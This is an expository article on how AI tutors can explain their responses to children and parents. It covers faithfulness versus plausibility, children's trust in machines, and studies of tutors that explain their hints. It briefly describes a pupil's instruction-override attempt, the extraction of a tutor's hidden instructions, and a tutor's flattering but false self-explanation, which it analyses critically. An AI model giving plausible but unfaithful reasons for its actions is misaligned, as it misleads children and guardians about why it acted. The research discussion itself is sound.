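# Explaining an AI tutor's responses to children and their guardians

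## What a child or parent is asking when they ask why

An AI tutor is software that uses artificial intelligence to teach, by giving hints, asking questions, commenting on answers or choosing exercises. Older tutors follow rules their designers wrote in advance. Many recent ones run on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. A company then gives the model instructions about teaching. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to give people the reasons for what such systems do. Much of its research has served engineers and data scientists, as Khosravi, Buckingham Shum and colleagues (2022) observed in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in education*. A child and her guardian (a parent or other adult with legal responsibility for her) need a different kind of explanation from these specialists, because neither can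 inspect the software and the child may still be learning to add fractions.

In this invented example, a ten-year-old is practising at home with a tutor that runs on a language model. She types 3/4 + 1/2 = 4/6, and the tutor replies, "What do you notice about the bottom numbers?" She asks why it did not just give her the answer. On Friday her father reads in the tutor's weekly report that she is behind, and he asks why the tutor reported that.

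She added 3/4 and 1/2 by adding the top numbers, then the bottom numbers, and got 4/6. Since 1/2 is the same as 2/4, the sum is 5/4, and her answer is smaller than the 3/4 she began with. Her mistake is much easier to see than what would count as an answer to her question or her father's.

### Five questions behind one word

She may only want to know whether the mathematics is right, which anyone who can add fractions can check without knowing anything about the software. Her father's question is harder, because "behind" is an estimate, which could be wrong even if the tutor explains it clearly. Khosravi and colleagues give the example of a system that overestimates what students have mastered and so gives them false confidence going into exams.

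More probably she is asking about the tutoring move, which is the tutor's choice between asking a question, giving a hint and showing the answer. In that case, the reply has to come from a teaching policy. Khosravi and colleagues describe a tutoring system with a screen for this purpose, where a student can open the question "Why am I delivered this hint?" and then see how the system chose it.

Her father mainly wants to know what information about his daughter the tutor used. Did it count wrong answers, time, or exercises she never opened? Is she behind her class, the school's timetable, or her own pace last month? Some researchers build "scrutable" systems, which let a learner look up the answers to questions such as "What is modelled about me?" and find out where the data came from. Khosravi and colleagues explain that the word was chosen because scrutinising a system takes real effort,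 and even then a learner may understand only part of a sophisticated one.

A curious child might go further and ask how the model came to produce these exact words, including "notice", and "bottom numbers" instead of "denominators". Almost nothing a teacher knows about fractions would help answer that question.

A child or parent who asks why may also be asking who set the rules. Somebody decided that the tutor should hold back answers, and the same person or someone else decided when a child counts as "behind". A parent who wants a rule changed needs to know whom to ask, and who set the rule also affects who legally owes the family an explanation.

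A good answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. Suppose the tutor tells the girl, "You learn more when you find the mistake yourself." That is a reasonable explanation for the tutoring move, but she doesn't learn from it whether 4/6 is wrong, that the tutor treats every child this way, or that a company wrote the policy. Suppose the father reads that she has mastered three fraction skills out of eight. He learns something about the data, but not who picked the eight skills or why three is too few for a child in her second week of fractions.

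### What happens between her sum and the reply

Products differ, but the main parts of a language-model tutor are similar enough to follow in order.

When the girl presses enter, the application puts her message into a longer text, with instructions near the top that she never sees. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), ChatGPT's tutoring setting, study mode, runs on custom instructions that the company wrote with teachers, scientists and specialists in pedagogy. In *OpenAI: Introducing study mode* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison describes asking the model for those instructions in several ways and getting the same text each time. That text includes the line "Guide users, don't just give answers." It is probably genuine, but it is unconfirmed because it came from the model rather than the company. If the girl's tutor has a similar instruction, that instruction is a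 large part of the true answer to her complaint. The rest of this invented case assumes that her tutor is instructed to ask a question first and show the answer only after two wrong tries.

An instruction like this makes a certain reply likely but doesn't guarantee it. OpenAI chose written instructions for study mode because it could revise them quickly, and accepted that this would lead to "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations." It also designed study mode with college students in mind, which matters if a ten-year-old is using it.

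The next thing to explain is the information the system holds about the pupil. Khosravi and colleagues define a learner model as the machine's set of beliefs about a learner's knowledge, goals, preferences and other attributes. In many tutors it is a list of small skills with a level beside each. They describe RiPPLE, a platform for university courses that estimates a student's competence in each topic with a version of the Elo rating system, best known from chess. It shows the results as coloured bars and labels a topic "calibrating" when the student has answered too few questions for an estimate. That label would be useful in a report to parents. A language-model tutor may keep a less structured record. Study mode relies on questions about skill level and on memory from previous chats, neither of which has to include a score. The girl's weekly report needs some kind of count, so suppose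 it treats every unopened exercise as one she cannot do.

The application may also add lesson material. CSUN's guide to study mode, *ChatGPT Edu Study Mode Now Available*, says students can upload images or PDF files for it to work from; the girl might upload a textbook page on common denominators. The application also includes earlier messages from the same conversation, up to a limit. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, notes that ChatGPT shortens long conversations, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. If a tutor seems to have forgotten the start of the lesson, those messages may have been cut.

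Once the text is assembled, the language model converts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates how probable each possible next token is, picks one, and repeats this until the reply is complete. The probabilities come from an enormous set of numbers adjusted during training. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI writes that models are "not explicitly programmed but instead learn from a broad range of data". The program contains no line instructing the tutor to ask about bottom numbers. Some models first write out private reasoning, which OpenAI withholds from the user and from the company that built the application, except perhaps in summary, so the people who sell the tutor may be unable to read it either.

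Finally, the checks around the model can affect what a child reads. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists monitoring and policy enforcement among the product layers outside the model. If a safety filter blocks a reply and replaces it with a stock sentence, an account of the model's reasoning would not explain why the child saw that sentence.

A diagram of these parts is one kind of explanation. *A Computing Education Perspective on AI Explainability*, by Issa and Romeike, presents a "glass-box" map of PapagAI, a tool that comments on students' reflective writing. The map traces a student's text through each module to the final feedback. A map like this helps explain how the system works in general, but not why the girl's sum got the reply it did.

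### Who gave the instructions

The hidden instructions come from more than one author and are ranked. The *Model Spec* puts OpenAI's fixed rules first, then rules OpenAI can vary by product or by the user's age, then instructions from the developer (the company that builds an application on the model), then the user's requests, and finally defaults that anyone can override.

One of OpenAI's worked examples is a maths tutor. The developer has told the model that the user is in ninth grade and that it should give hints but never the full solution. The pupil tells the model to ignore its instructions and solve a word problem about a rectangular garden. The reply that OpenAI marks as correct offers to solve it together and asks how the pupil might turn the description into an equation. This is sensible tutoring, but it doesn't answer the question "why won't you tell me?", because it never mentions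 that the developer made a rule. OpenAI notes that users may be unaware of developer messages and that their goals may differ from the developer's.

OpenAI promises to let people see the important rules and reasons behind a model's behaviour in its own products. It encourages outside developers to do the same but does not require it. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) covers users aged 13 to 17, so OpenAI's rules for young people do not cover a child as young as this girl. If her tutor ran on an OpenAI model, at least two companies would have shaped the reply she received. Both companies' instructions would take priority over her request, and her family might have a relationship with only one of them.

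### Tutors that run on written rules

Older, rule-based tutors are easier to question. *Explainable AI in education* (Bellas, Ooge and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Digital Education Hub, divides AI into systems that hold human knowledge as rules and systems that extract patterns from data. It gives the example of a mechanic working on a car that clicks when it turns. A rule-based assistant matches the symptom to past cases, finds that clicking while turning means a faulty joint, and can cite the match as its reason. A small neural network turns the sound, the car's action and the car's age into numbers, multiplies them by weights and returns an 85% probability that the joint is at fault. The mechanic could read every weight, such as 0.8 or −0.3, without finding a reason they would recognise.

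A rule-based fractions tutor might have a rule to ask about the bottom numbers if the top number in a pupil's answer is the sum of the two tops and the bottom number is the sum of the two bottoms. When the pupil asks why, the tutor can show the rule in plain words, and this explanation will be true because the rule produced the question. Bellas and colleagues say this approach made explanations so easy that it dominated AI in education until generative AI arrived.

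The advantage has limits. Khosravi and colleagues note that rules become harder for ordinary users to follow as they grow in number and detail. A rule can also fire on a false diagnosis, since the girl may have mistyped or copied from her brother. And the rule records what its author decided but not why. Still, the older tutors can dependably answer the question about the tutoring move, which a language-model tutor has to do by other means.

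### True reasons and convincing ones

A language model can write a fluent, kind-sounding reason for anything, so researchers separate two properties of an explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the system's true reasoning process. A tutor's explanation is faithful if it correctly states what caused the response, and plausible if it sounds right to the reader, whether or not it is faithful.

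An explanation can be faithful, believable, both or neither, and the invented case has an example of each. "I have to let you try twice before I show the answer" is faithful, given the instruction supposed above, and a child will readily believe it. "I could see you were nearly there" is just as believable and nicer to hear, but it is false, because the tutor did not judge how near she was and would have held back the answer from anyone. If her father reads in the report that she is behind because she left eleven exercises unopened, he is reading the real cause, but he may well not believe it because he has watched her do fractions correctly at the kitchen table. If the tutor told the girl that it does not know how to add fractions, that would be false, and after a week of lessons she would not believe it.

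Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. A girl who hears that she was nearly there will not ask more questions, even if that wasn't the tutor's reason, whereas a father who hears an odd reason will. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue in its own right. Writers can still give ten-year-olds explanations they can take in, because being easy to follow is different from being convincing, and a short true sentence can be easy to follow.

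*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) stresses that an explanation can be objectively right about the task and still be unfaithful, if the system reached the same conclusion in a different way. For example, "4/6 is wrong because quarters and halves are pieces of different sizes" is sound mathematics, but it is not why the software marked her wrong if the software only compared her line with an answer key.

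### The forms an explanation can take

XAI-ED, the framework that Khosravi and colleagues proposed in the same 2022 paper, brings together much of the vocabulary for explanations in education. Designers using it consider six things: who the explanation is for, how it should benefit them, how to present it, what kind of AI model it explains, how to design the interface with its users, and what could go wrong. The framework distinguishes global explanations, which cover a whole system, from local ones, which cover a single output. The girl and her father both want local ones. The framework names parents as stakeholders, but none of its four case studies lists them among the main ones, and none involves primary-school children. It also predates the spread of language-model tutors, and most of the examples in the paper used models that people can interpret directly.

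Six forms recur in research and in products. In the fractions case they would look like this:

- A why explanation names the factors behind the response: "I asked about the bottom numbers because you added 4 and 2 to get 6."
- A why-not explanation accounts for what the tutor did not do: "I didn't show the answer because you had only tried once."
- A what-if explanation shows what would change the outcome: "If you had written 5/4, I would have gone on to the next sum."
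- A worked example goes through a similar problem in full: "1/2 + 1/4 is 2/4 + 1/4, which makes 3/4."
- A cited source points to the material behind the reply: "This question comes from the page on common denominators in your textbook."
- A stated confidence says how sure the system is: "I think you added the bottom numbers, but you may have mistyped."

The worked example explains only the mathematics, while the why-not sentence deals with the tutoring move. What-if explanations, also called counterfactual explanations, suit the father because they can show him what would move his daughter out of "behind". Khosravi and colleagues describe a known weakness of these explanations, which is that several can be true at once, each suggesting a different story. The report might change if she opened the eleven exercises, or if she got the next five sums right. A father who hears only about the sums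 will sit her down to practise arithmetic she may already know.

### Three tests

Judging an explanation in any of these forms requires testing separately whether it accurately describes the system, whether the reader understands it, and whether it improves what the reader does next.

The truth of an explanation is the hardest thing to establish for a language model, because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly and researchers rely on indirect measures, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that a check must be able to prove the explanation wrong, a condition that a family could apply at home. If the tutor says that it shows answers after two tries, the girl can type a second wrong answer and see what happens. She has no similar way to test "I could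 see you were nearly there." Even for the first explanation, one trial will not settle much, because instructed models can be inconsistent, and the same paper follows Jacovi and Goldberg in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

It is easy to confuse understanding a system with feeling comfortable with it. Issa and Romeike define understanding well, as the ability to form an accurate mental model of what a system does, what data it uses and where its limits lie. They gave their map and other materials to university students and reported a survey with a sample of 18. The share willing to use such a tool to reflect on classroom experience rose from 45.5% to 66.7%, and the share worried about privacy rose from 60% to 75%. These results measure attitudes, and none of the reported items asked students to describe how the tool worked or predict what it would do, so the survey cannot show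 whether their mental models had become more accurate. Prediction is a better measure of understanding, and researchers use the word simulatability for how far an explanation helps someone predict a system's behaviour in new cases. For the girl, the test would be whether she can say what the tutor will do if she gets the next sum wrong.

The purpose of an explanation is to improve what the reader does next. The girl should do better on 2/3 + 1/6 and also doubt the tutor when it is wrong, and her father should end up helping with the right thing. An explanation can be true and well understood and still fail at this. Once the girl knows that two wrong tries unlock the answer, she can type 1/1 twice. Khosravi and colleagues report behaviour of this kind from RiPPLE. When the system flagged students' comments as too similar to earlier ones, some students made trivial changes and resubmitted.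 Others said they avoided questions they were unsure of, to protect the rating on display. A false explanation can also have a good effect. If the tutor says "I could see you were nearly there", the girl might try again and find the common denominator by herself. But if her father took it as information about how near she was, he would be worse placed to help her than if the tutor had given no reason.

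## How children judge explanations that come from machines

Psychologists often use the selective-trust design to study whom a child believes. The child meets two sources, such as two people or a person and a machine, and says which one she would ask a question. Both sources then answer, and she says whose answer she accepts. The experimenter can have one source give wrong answers or empty explanations and see whether the child's choices change. The design is meant to measure epistemic trust, the child's expectation that a source will give an accurate explanation.

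### A voice assistant against a peer and a teacher

*How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* (Haber, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used this design with children aged 4 to 6. In one experiment, 143 children chose between a voice assistant and a peer. In another, 167 chose between the assistant and a classroom teacher.

On a video call, each child looked at photographs of Alexa, Siri and Google Home and picked the one she knew most about as her assistant for the session. For each of five topics (aeroplanes, electric lights, fish, rain and plants), the child said whether she would rather ask the assistant or a human, and the experimenter then read out an explanation from each. One explanation was circular, repeating the question in other words ("It rains because water falls from the sky and gets us wet"), and the other gave a cause ("It rains because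 the clouds fill with water and get too heavy"). For about half the children, the non-circular explanation always came from the assistant, and for the rest it always came from the human.

In both experiments, children preferred to ask the assistant and preferred its explanations. When asked, most children said the assistant was good at explaining, even if all five of its explanations had been circular. But children who had heard five real explanations from the peer split about evenly on whether the peer was good at explaining.

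In Haber and colleagues' experiment comparing an assistant with a teacher, more children sided, over the five topics, with whichever gave the non-circular explanations. When asked who was better at science, children picked the assistant if it had given the better explanations but split evenly if the teacher had. These results support a weaker claim than Haber and colleagues' conclusion that children seem to ignore the quality of an explanation when it comes from an assistant.

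The peer experiment shows a trace of the same pattern. More children sided with the peer when the peer's explanations were non-circular, while the number siding with the assistant did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Each child had to choose one source or the other, so more children choosing the peer meant fewer choosing the assistant. Both results therefore reflect the same shift, which was harder to detect in the larger group that sided with the assistant. In both experiments, though, children rated the assistant's circular explanations as good.

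The comparison was uneven, as Haber and colleagues acknowledge. The assistant was a device the child already knew, while the teacher and the peer were generic pictures. Children may also have guessed that the study was about the devices and chosen them to be helpful. The experimenter asked whose answer the child liked, and a child can like an answer without believing it. One of the "circular" explanations, that aeroplanes fly because they go fast enough to stay in the air, is also partly right, so a child who liked it was not badly mistaken.

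### How children treat a weak answer

Young children expect good explanations from people. In their review of earlier research, Haber and colleagues report that preschoolers ask more than 76 information-seeking questions an hour and keep asking when an answer does not satisfy them. From about age four, they prefer non-circular explanations to circular ones when both come from people. Families with a smart speaker at home see some of the same persistence when children reword a question until the device gives the right answer.

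A child may accept an answer from Alexa that she would question from an adult because she is used to the device or values its speed. Haber and colleagues also suggest that a circular answer from a person is a sign that the person knows little, but that children may not interpret a machine's answer that way. If children see the device as a tool that produces information, they have no reason to take an empty answer as evidence of ignorance.

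This suggestion is untested, but it would matter for the girl working on fractions in the invented case. Suppose she asks why the tutor wants to know about the bottom numbers, and it replies, "Because I wanted you to look at the bottom numbers." She would probably ask "why?" again if her father gave that answer, but a younger child, at least, might not question it if it came from a tutor.

### What children believe about the machine

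In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) changed only what children heard about a robot and measured how that affected their trust. Across three studies, 287 children aged 6 to 9 saw pictures of robots that were identical except for their colour. The experimenter said that one robot could understand, remember and make choices; another could feel happy, sad or loving; a third could feel hungry, tired or sick; and a fourth could do none of these things.

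In the first study, 95 children rated how much they would like to learn from each robot, on a scale from 0 to 3. The thinking robot averaged 2.25, the feeling robot 2.07, the robot with bodily sensations 1.86 and the robot with no mind 1.27. Children also rated the feeling robot as the nicest. When children in a later study had to choose which robot to trust, they chose the thinking robot over the feeling one on factual matters but not on social ones.

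A few words about a machine's abilities were therefore enough to change how willing children were to learn from it. A tutor can use such words about itself. "I could see you were nearly there" gives the girl a false reason, and it might also make her trust the tutor more because it implies that the tutor watches and understands her. That second effect is a guess, because in these studies the descriptions always came from an adult, not the robot.

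Children also learn from a machine's record. In *Shall I Trust You?*, Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020) had 94 Italian children aged 3 to 9 play a guessing game with either a person or a small humanoid robot. The partner always guessed first which of two boxes hid a doll. The researchers counted how many rounds passed before the child copied the partner's guess three times in a row, then how long the child took to stop copying when the partner became unreliable and to start again once it recovered. Children attributed much less of a mind to the robot than to the person, but overall they trusted the two about equally. Neither partner explained anything, so the results show that children can adjust their trust in a machine by watching whether it is right. They can adjust their trust in a tutor this way only when they find out that it was wrong.

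### Steps that look right

The explanations in the experiments with voice assistants and robots were short, whereas a language model writes at length and sets out its answer in numbered steps or shows its working. In *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024) used two workshops with 26 middle-school girls to study how this affects readers.

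The girls saw screenshots of five ChatGPT replies and marked each one as correct, incorrect or unsure. Three replies were wrong: a long multiplication, a list of research papers on machine learning, and instructions for adding a line break to a comment in Google Docs. The girls marked these three replies as correct 59% of the time. They made this mistake most often with the Google Docs instructions, which 73% of them marked as correct.

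Their reasons were mostly about how the replies looked. Some girls trusted the Google Docs reply because it numbered its steps, and others trusted the list of papers because it gave dates and the titles seemed related. Solyst and colleagues call this "aesthetic legitimacy". They use "perceived transparency" for the effect of a reply that appears to show its reasoning.

The multiplication problem is the clearest case of perceived transparency. The correct answer to 32,874 × 34,918 is 1,147,894,332, but the paper lists ChatGPT's answer as 1147010. A rough estimate would have shown the error, since 30,000 × 30,000 is already 900 million. But the reply included the working, and one girl accepted it because "it did the process of normal multiplication". Others reasoned that calculators have been solving such problems correctly for years.

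Some girls could catch the error in this case only because they could read the steps, although later writers cite the case as proof that logical-looking steps mislead children. In one workshop, a few girls noticed something odd in the working and did the multiplication themselves. Others saw them and tried it too, and only 36% of that group accepted the answer. In the other workshop, hardly anyone checked, and 67% accepted it. The groups had 14 and 12 girls, and the girls in the first were copying one another, so one or two sceptics could account for much of the gap.

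When the researchers revealed the answers, the girls' overtrust gave way to what Solyst and colleagues call disillusionment. The girls had earlier struggled to think of any drawbacks to ChatGPT, but now one asked why anybody should trust it on medical questions if it could not multiply. They remained hopeful about the future, and soon afterwards some proposed that AI could end world hunger or solve cancer.

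The girls' disillusionment doesn't show that they learned calibrated trust, which means relying on a system when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong. The workshops had no further round of correct and incorrect replies after the reveal, so the girls may have become better at telling the two apart, or they may have started to doubt every reply equally.

### Comparing an explanation with an answer

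In *AI just keeps guessing*, Dangol, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave 21 children aged 6 to 11 puzzles they could check for themselves. The puzzles came from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which researchers made to test reasoning in AI. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The player works out the rule and applies it to a new grid.

The children solved a puzzle, then pressed a button to have GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, attempt the same one. Another button had it explain its solution in simple language. GPT-4o often failed, which surprised and delighted the children. The model dates from 2024, so its failures are weak evidence about current models, but how the children handled the explanations is still informative. GPT-4o was explaining its own answer, which is closer to what a child asks of a tutor than an explanation of rain is.

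Several children noticed when the explanation and the answer did not match. Hana, who was 8 (the names are pseudonyms), pointed at the text and then at the grid and said they had nothing to do with each other. "It's like someone who is not listening," she said. Juno, who was 7, read that the AI had followed a pattern but could see only red squares.

Children found mistakes inside the text harder to spot. In another group, the explanation said that the AI had kept the corners white and that the result looked like a teal frame around a white centre. Finn, aged 10, thought, "The explanation is right; it just did it wrong," but Noa, aged 11, saw that a teal frame cannot have white corners. Ren, also 10, admitted that he did not understand a different explanation, which mentioned a pattern without describing it.

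Juno also found a test that needed no reading. He pressed the answer button repeatedly and saw the solution change each time, which led Hana to make the remark that gave the paper its title. A child could test a tutor in a similar way by asking it the same "why" question twice.

The conditions made mismatches easier to spot. Adults sat with every group and asked questions, the children had usually solved the puzzle first, and the answer was a picture beside the text. Dangol and colleagues describe the mismatches the children spotted but do not count the ones they missed. A match would not have proved an explanation faithful, since GPT-4o could have produced a grid one way and then written a different rule that happened to fit it.

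### Sounding sure and being sure

One remedy is to have the machine indicate how sure it is. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which 115 learners aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots. They could adjust a confidence slider, which changed only the wording of the replies. On the lowest setting, a reply would begin with something like "I'm not sure, but...", and on the highest, with "The answer is..." Each reply also came with a confidence bar from 0 to 100, meant to show how sure the model was of its answer. A pupil could therefore build a chatbot that sounded certain while the bar stayed low.

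Separating the two was sensible, but none of the study's three research questions covered whether the bar changed what pupils believed. The workshops instead showed how pupils used confident wording. One pupil, aged 10 to 13, had built one chatbot to give wrong answers and another for schoolwork. The pupil turned confidence and assertiveness "way up" on the first, and left confidence at medium on the second so that it would accept correction. This pupil understood that a confident tone can go with a false answer. A high-school pupil learned the same thing by testing a chatbot with both settings on high, which refused to admit a mistake.

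In a 2026 study by Li, Song and colleagues, as summarised by Ozturk and colleagues, learners using an imperfect teaching chatbot often engaged shallowly and missed its errors, but they adopted fewer wrong answers when the chatbot expressed uncertainty. The summary doesn't include the learners' ages or the size of the effect, so it is unclear whether the result holds for primary-school children. It also doesn't cover whether the learners rejected more right answers, in which case their trust would not be calibrated.

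A warning that an answer may be wrong is useful only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones. A chatbot with its slider on low says "I'm not sure" before everything, including the answer to 2 + 2, so the warning doesn't help a child decide which answers to check. Dangol and colleagues recommend colour-coded confidence levels for children, but caution that children may assume a high-confidence answer is always correct. The father in the invented case would face the same problem if "behind" were marked green for high confidence.

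### Hidden errors and a false explanation

Ozturk and colleagues also made the chatbots give wrong answers. A separate language model graded each pupil's instructions for clarity, specificity and coherence. If any grade was low, the software rewrote the chatbot's reply to be fluent but false, and nothing on the screen showed the change. The rewriting stopped once the instructions were good enough. In ToyTalk, the version for younger children, instructors could insert the errors themselves. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) describes a lesson in which children checked the toy's claims against a text they had read.

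The secret rewriting may have misled one middle-school pupil about cause and effect. After the chatbot had made a lot of errors, the pupil added a rule telling it always to double-check information, and the errors became less frequent. The pupil credited the rule, having seen the words "double check the information" in the panel that displays the model's reasoning. But adding a clear rule could also have raised the grade for the instructions, which would have switched off the secret rewriting. If that happened, the chatbot may have checked nothing. The pupil's theory was reasonable given the evidence, but the real cause would have been in a part of the system that no pupil could see.

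Other pupils considered a chatbot trustworthy if it did what it was designed to do, even if that meant giving wrong answers. Of the 34 hobby chatbots that the 10- to 13-year-olds built, ten were meant to give wrong or nonsensical replies. One pupil, who had built one chatbot to be wrong, called both of their chatbots "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do pretty well". Adults talk about the reliability of tools in the same way. But the chatbots often didn't work as intended. Ozturk and colleagues used a language model to score 1,568 message turns from 61 of the middle- and high-school chatbots, and only 45% of the messages fitted the purpose that the pupil had written down. Hobby chatbots by the 10- to 13-year-olds followed their designs least closely.

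This idea of trust could be a problem with a tutor. A child who thinks a machine is trustworthy if it does its job may accept "I'm here to help you learn" as a good enough reason for anything the tutor does.

### What changes with age

Preschoolers already distinguish between good and bad sources, but they trust machines a lot. In Haber and colleagues' peer experiment, age made no difference among children aged 4 to 6. In the teacher experiment, 6-year-olds favored the teacher more than 4-year-olds did, perhaps because they had spent more time with teachers. Di Dio and colleagues found that 3-year-olds were slightly more likely to trust the person over the robot, and 7-year-olds slightly more likely to trust the robot.

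Between about 7 and 9, children begin to consider what a machine is good at. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi found that only children aged 8 and over were clearly more eager to learn from the thinking robot than from the one that could feel hungry or tired. By 9, children rated the robot that could feel hungry or tired no higher as a teacher than the robot with no mind. Children can become more discerning without trusting machines less. Haber and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 7- and 8-year-olds were more willing than 4- and 5-year-olds to ask a voice assistant factual questions. Ozturk and colleagues review research finding that older children are less inclined to treat machines as human but more inclined to trust their information, while schoolchildren are more sceptical than adults of robots that make mistakes. Children may come to expect more of machines as they grow up, and so react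 more strongly when a machine disappoints them.

The evidence here for ages 10 to 18 comes from workshops. Ozturk and colleagues compared pupils' final slider settings for their chatbots, on a scale from 1 to 3. The average confidence setting fell with age, from 2.68 among the youngest pupils (second and third grade) to 2.62 at ages 10 to 13 and 2.29 at ages 14 to 18. The transparency setting, which made a chatbot more open about its limits, rose from 2.18 to 2.28 to 2.59 across the same groups. In interviews, the oldest pupils often said they would trust a chatbot that admitted what it did not know, while pupils aged 10 to 13 talked more about whether it was kind and did its job.

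Age may not explain the differences between the groups, because each group attended a different programme with different content. The youngest pupils were at a summer school, the middle group at a two-day camp and the oldest on an online course. Only 15 pupils were over 13. For the youngest children, the researchers relied on teachers' accounts instead of interviews.

A child's knowledge of the subject may matter at least as much as her age. Dangol and colleagues cite research in which children aged 8 to 13 who knew a lot about Pokémon or Star Wars readily caught ChatGPT's mistakes on those subjects. A ten-year-old in her second week of fractions doesn't have the knowledge to catch a fractions tutor's mistakes as readily.

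### From facts about rain to facts about the tutor

In most of this research, children judged what machines told them about fish, sums and software menus. Only the ARC study routinely had them read a system's explanation of its own answer. A child who asks why the tutor withheld a solution is asking about the tutor's own behavior, so some of these findings apply to that question better than others.

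Presentation probably also influences how children judge a tutor's reasons. Children accepted replies because of numbered steps, visible working or a familiar source, and none of these depends on the subject. The effect could even be stronger for reasons than for replies, because children have less to check a tutor's reasons against.

Children's preference for a machine over a teacher is harder to apply to an AI tutor. Haber and colleagues offered children two sources that might both know why it rains. If a child asks why the tutor gave a hint, her teacher may not know, and the tutor is the only source available. Their experiment cannot show whether she would still think an empty answer was good. Trials of tutoring systems are closer to this situation, because some measured pupils' trust in a tutor that explained its own hints.

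Working out the answer themselves protected children best in the workshops, but this check also needs adapting for a tutor's reasons. Girls caught the false multiplication by doing it themselves, and children caught GPT-4o's errors because they had already solved the puzzle. A child cannot work out a tutor's reason this way. She can compare the reason with what the tutor does, as Hana and Juno compared a paragraph with a grid, but they could see both on one screen. A tutor's behaviour is spread over a week of lessons, and a ten-year-old will not remember most of it. A tutor could show its stated reason next to its last few actions, so that "I always let you try twice" appeared beside a list of the times it had and had not done so.

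## Experiments with tutoring systems that explain their choices

A ten-year-old cannot work out why a tutor gives a particular hint or exercise, but the designers of some tutors can, because they know the rule that picks it. Several research groups have shown learners how such a rule picks hints or exercises and measured the effects. Most participants were university students or teenagers, and the youngest in any controlled trial were 12.

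### A tutor that explained its hints

In *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), Conati, Barral and colleagues worked with the Adaptive CSP (ACSP) applet, which teaches university students the AC-3 algorithm. The algorithm solves puzzles in which variables must take values that do not clash, as in a timetable. Students see the variables and constraints as a diagram. They can apply the algorithm to one constraint at a time, let the program run by itself, undo steps or reset everything.

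The hints are about how students use these tools. To create them, researchers used a program to sort 110 earlier users, based on their records, into two clusters that differed in habits and in how much they learned. Another program then extracted the habits typical of each cluster. Students who learned less tended to reset frequently, while those who learned more tended to pause after clicking on a constraint. Each habit became a rule with a weight, and a designer wrote hints to match.

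The applet rescores a student after every action. In one example, a student matches none of the higher-learning rules, which have a total weight of 376, and so scores 0 for higher learning. The student also matches lower-learning rules with a combined weight of 432 out of 1,383, a score of about 0.31, so the applet predicts that the student will learn less. It then ranks the possible hints by the weights of the rules behind them. "Use Reset less frequently" gets 98, using the automatic solver less gets 87, and pausing longer between steps gets 18, so the student receives the hint about resetting.

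A button under the hint, labelled "Why am I delivered this hint?", opens the explanation. Three pages cover why the hint appeared, why the applet predicts lower learning, and where the rules came from. Three more show the arithmetic. The applet fills in the student's details from its current calculation, so the numbers on the page are the ones that produced the hint. Conati and colleagues wanted the pages to be accurate without overwhelming students, so they left out how the clustering worked. The explanation is faithful by design and learners have tried it, which is a rare combination, but these learners were adults.

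Even a page that accurately explains why a hint appeared does not show that resetting less would help. The rule behind the hint is based on a pattern in which students who reset often had learned less, but confusion may have caused the resetting rather than the reverse. Better evidence for the hints comes from an earlier trial with two groups of 19, in which students who received them learned more than students who did not.

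### More trust, but not clearly more understanding

In the explanation study, 72 university students took a test, solved three problems with the applet, took a second test and filled in a questionnaire. The applet gave 25 of them no hints because it classified them as learning well. That left 30 students who could open explanations and 17 who could not.

Of the 30, 24 opened at least one explanation. These 24 agreed more strongly than the 17 controls that the hints were helpful, that they would choose to have them again, and that they trusted the system to give appropriate hints. They did not learn significantly more than the controls. Between the tests, they made an average of 49% of the improvement possible for them, compared with 45% for the controls.

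The comparison excludes the six students who never opened an explanation, which probably makes the explanations look better than they were. One of the six had not found the hint useful and expected the explanation to be no better. Any control student with an equally low opinion of the hints stayed in the comparison, so part of the gap in ratings may come from the exclusion.

The questionnaire also asked whether students understood why they received hints in general, and why they received specific ones. Students who read the explanations, which accurately described how the hints worked, trusted the hints more, but their answers to these two questions did not differ significantly from those of other students. The groups were small, so theStudy could have missed a real effect. Conati and colleagues also relied on students' own reports of their understanding. A test of simulatability, such as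 asking students which hint would come next, would have been more informative.

Reading ability mattered even among these students. Strong readers found the hints less confusing with explanations than without them, while weaker readers tended to find them more confusing with explanations. Students looked at the explanation pages for an average of 38.5 seconds per hint, with a range from under a second to 140 seconds, and nobody opened the page on how the applet calculated a hint's rank. A primary-school version would need different text.

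### Students who rarely open an explanation

In the ACSP study, students low in need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy mental effort, spent less time on the explanations. Students low in conscientiousness, meaning self-discipline and planning, tended to learn more with explanations than without them, while highly conscientious students tended to learn less. A student low in both traits might therefore benefit from explanations but spend little time on them.

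Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, recruited 39 such people, again all university students. For 23 of them, the first page of the explanation opened automatically beside the hint, and a message asked them to reconsider if they closed it within 27 seconds. The other 16 had the original button. Three of the 23 received no hints, which left 20 in that group.

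Only 7 of the 16 students with the button used it, and 3 went past the first page. In the group with the automatic page, 14 of the 20 students went on to further pages. The automatic page seems to account for most of this difference, since 7 of the 10 students who saw the message dismissed it. Attention averaged 34 seconds per hint with the automatic page and 7 seconds with the button. It fell with repetition, and from the fourth time the page appeared, nobody looked at it for more than about five seconds.

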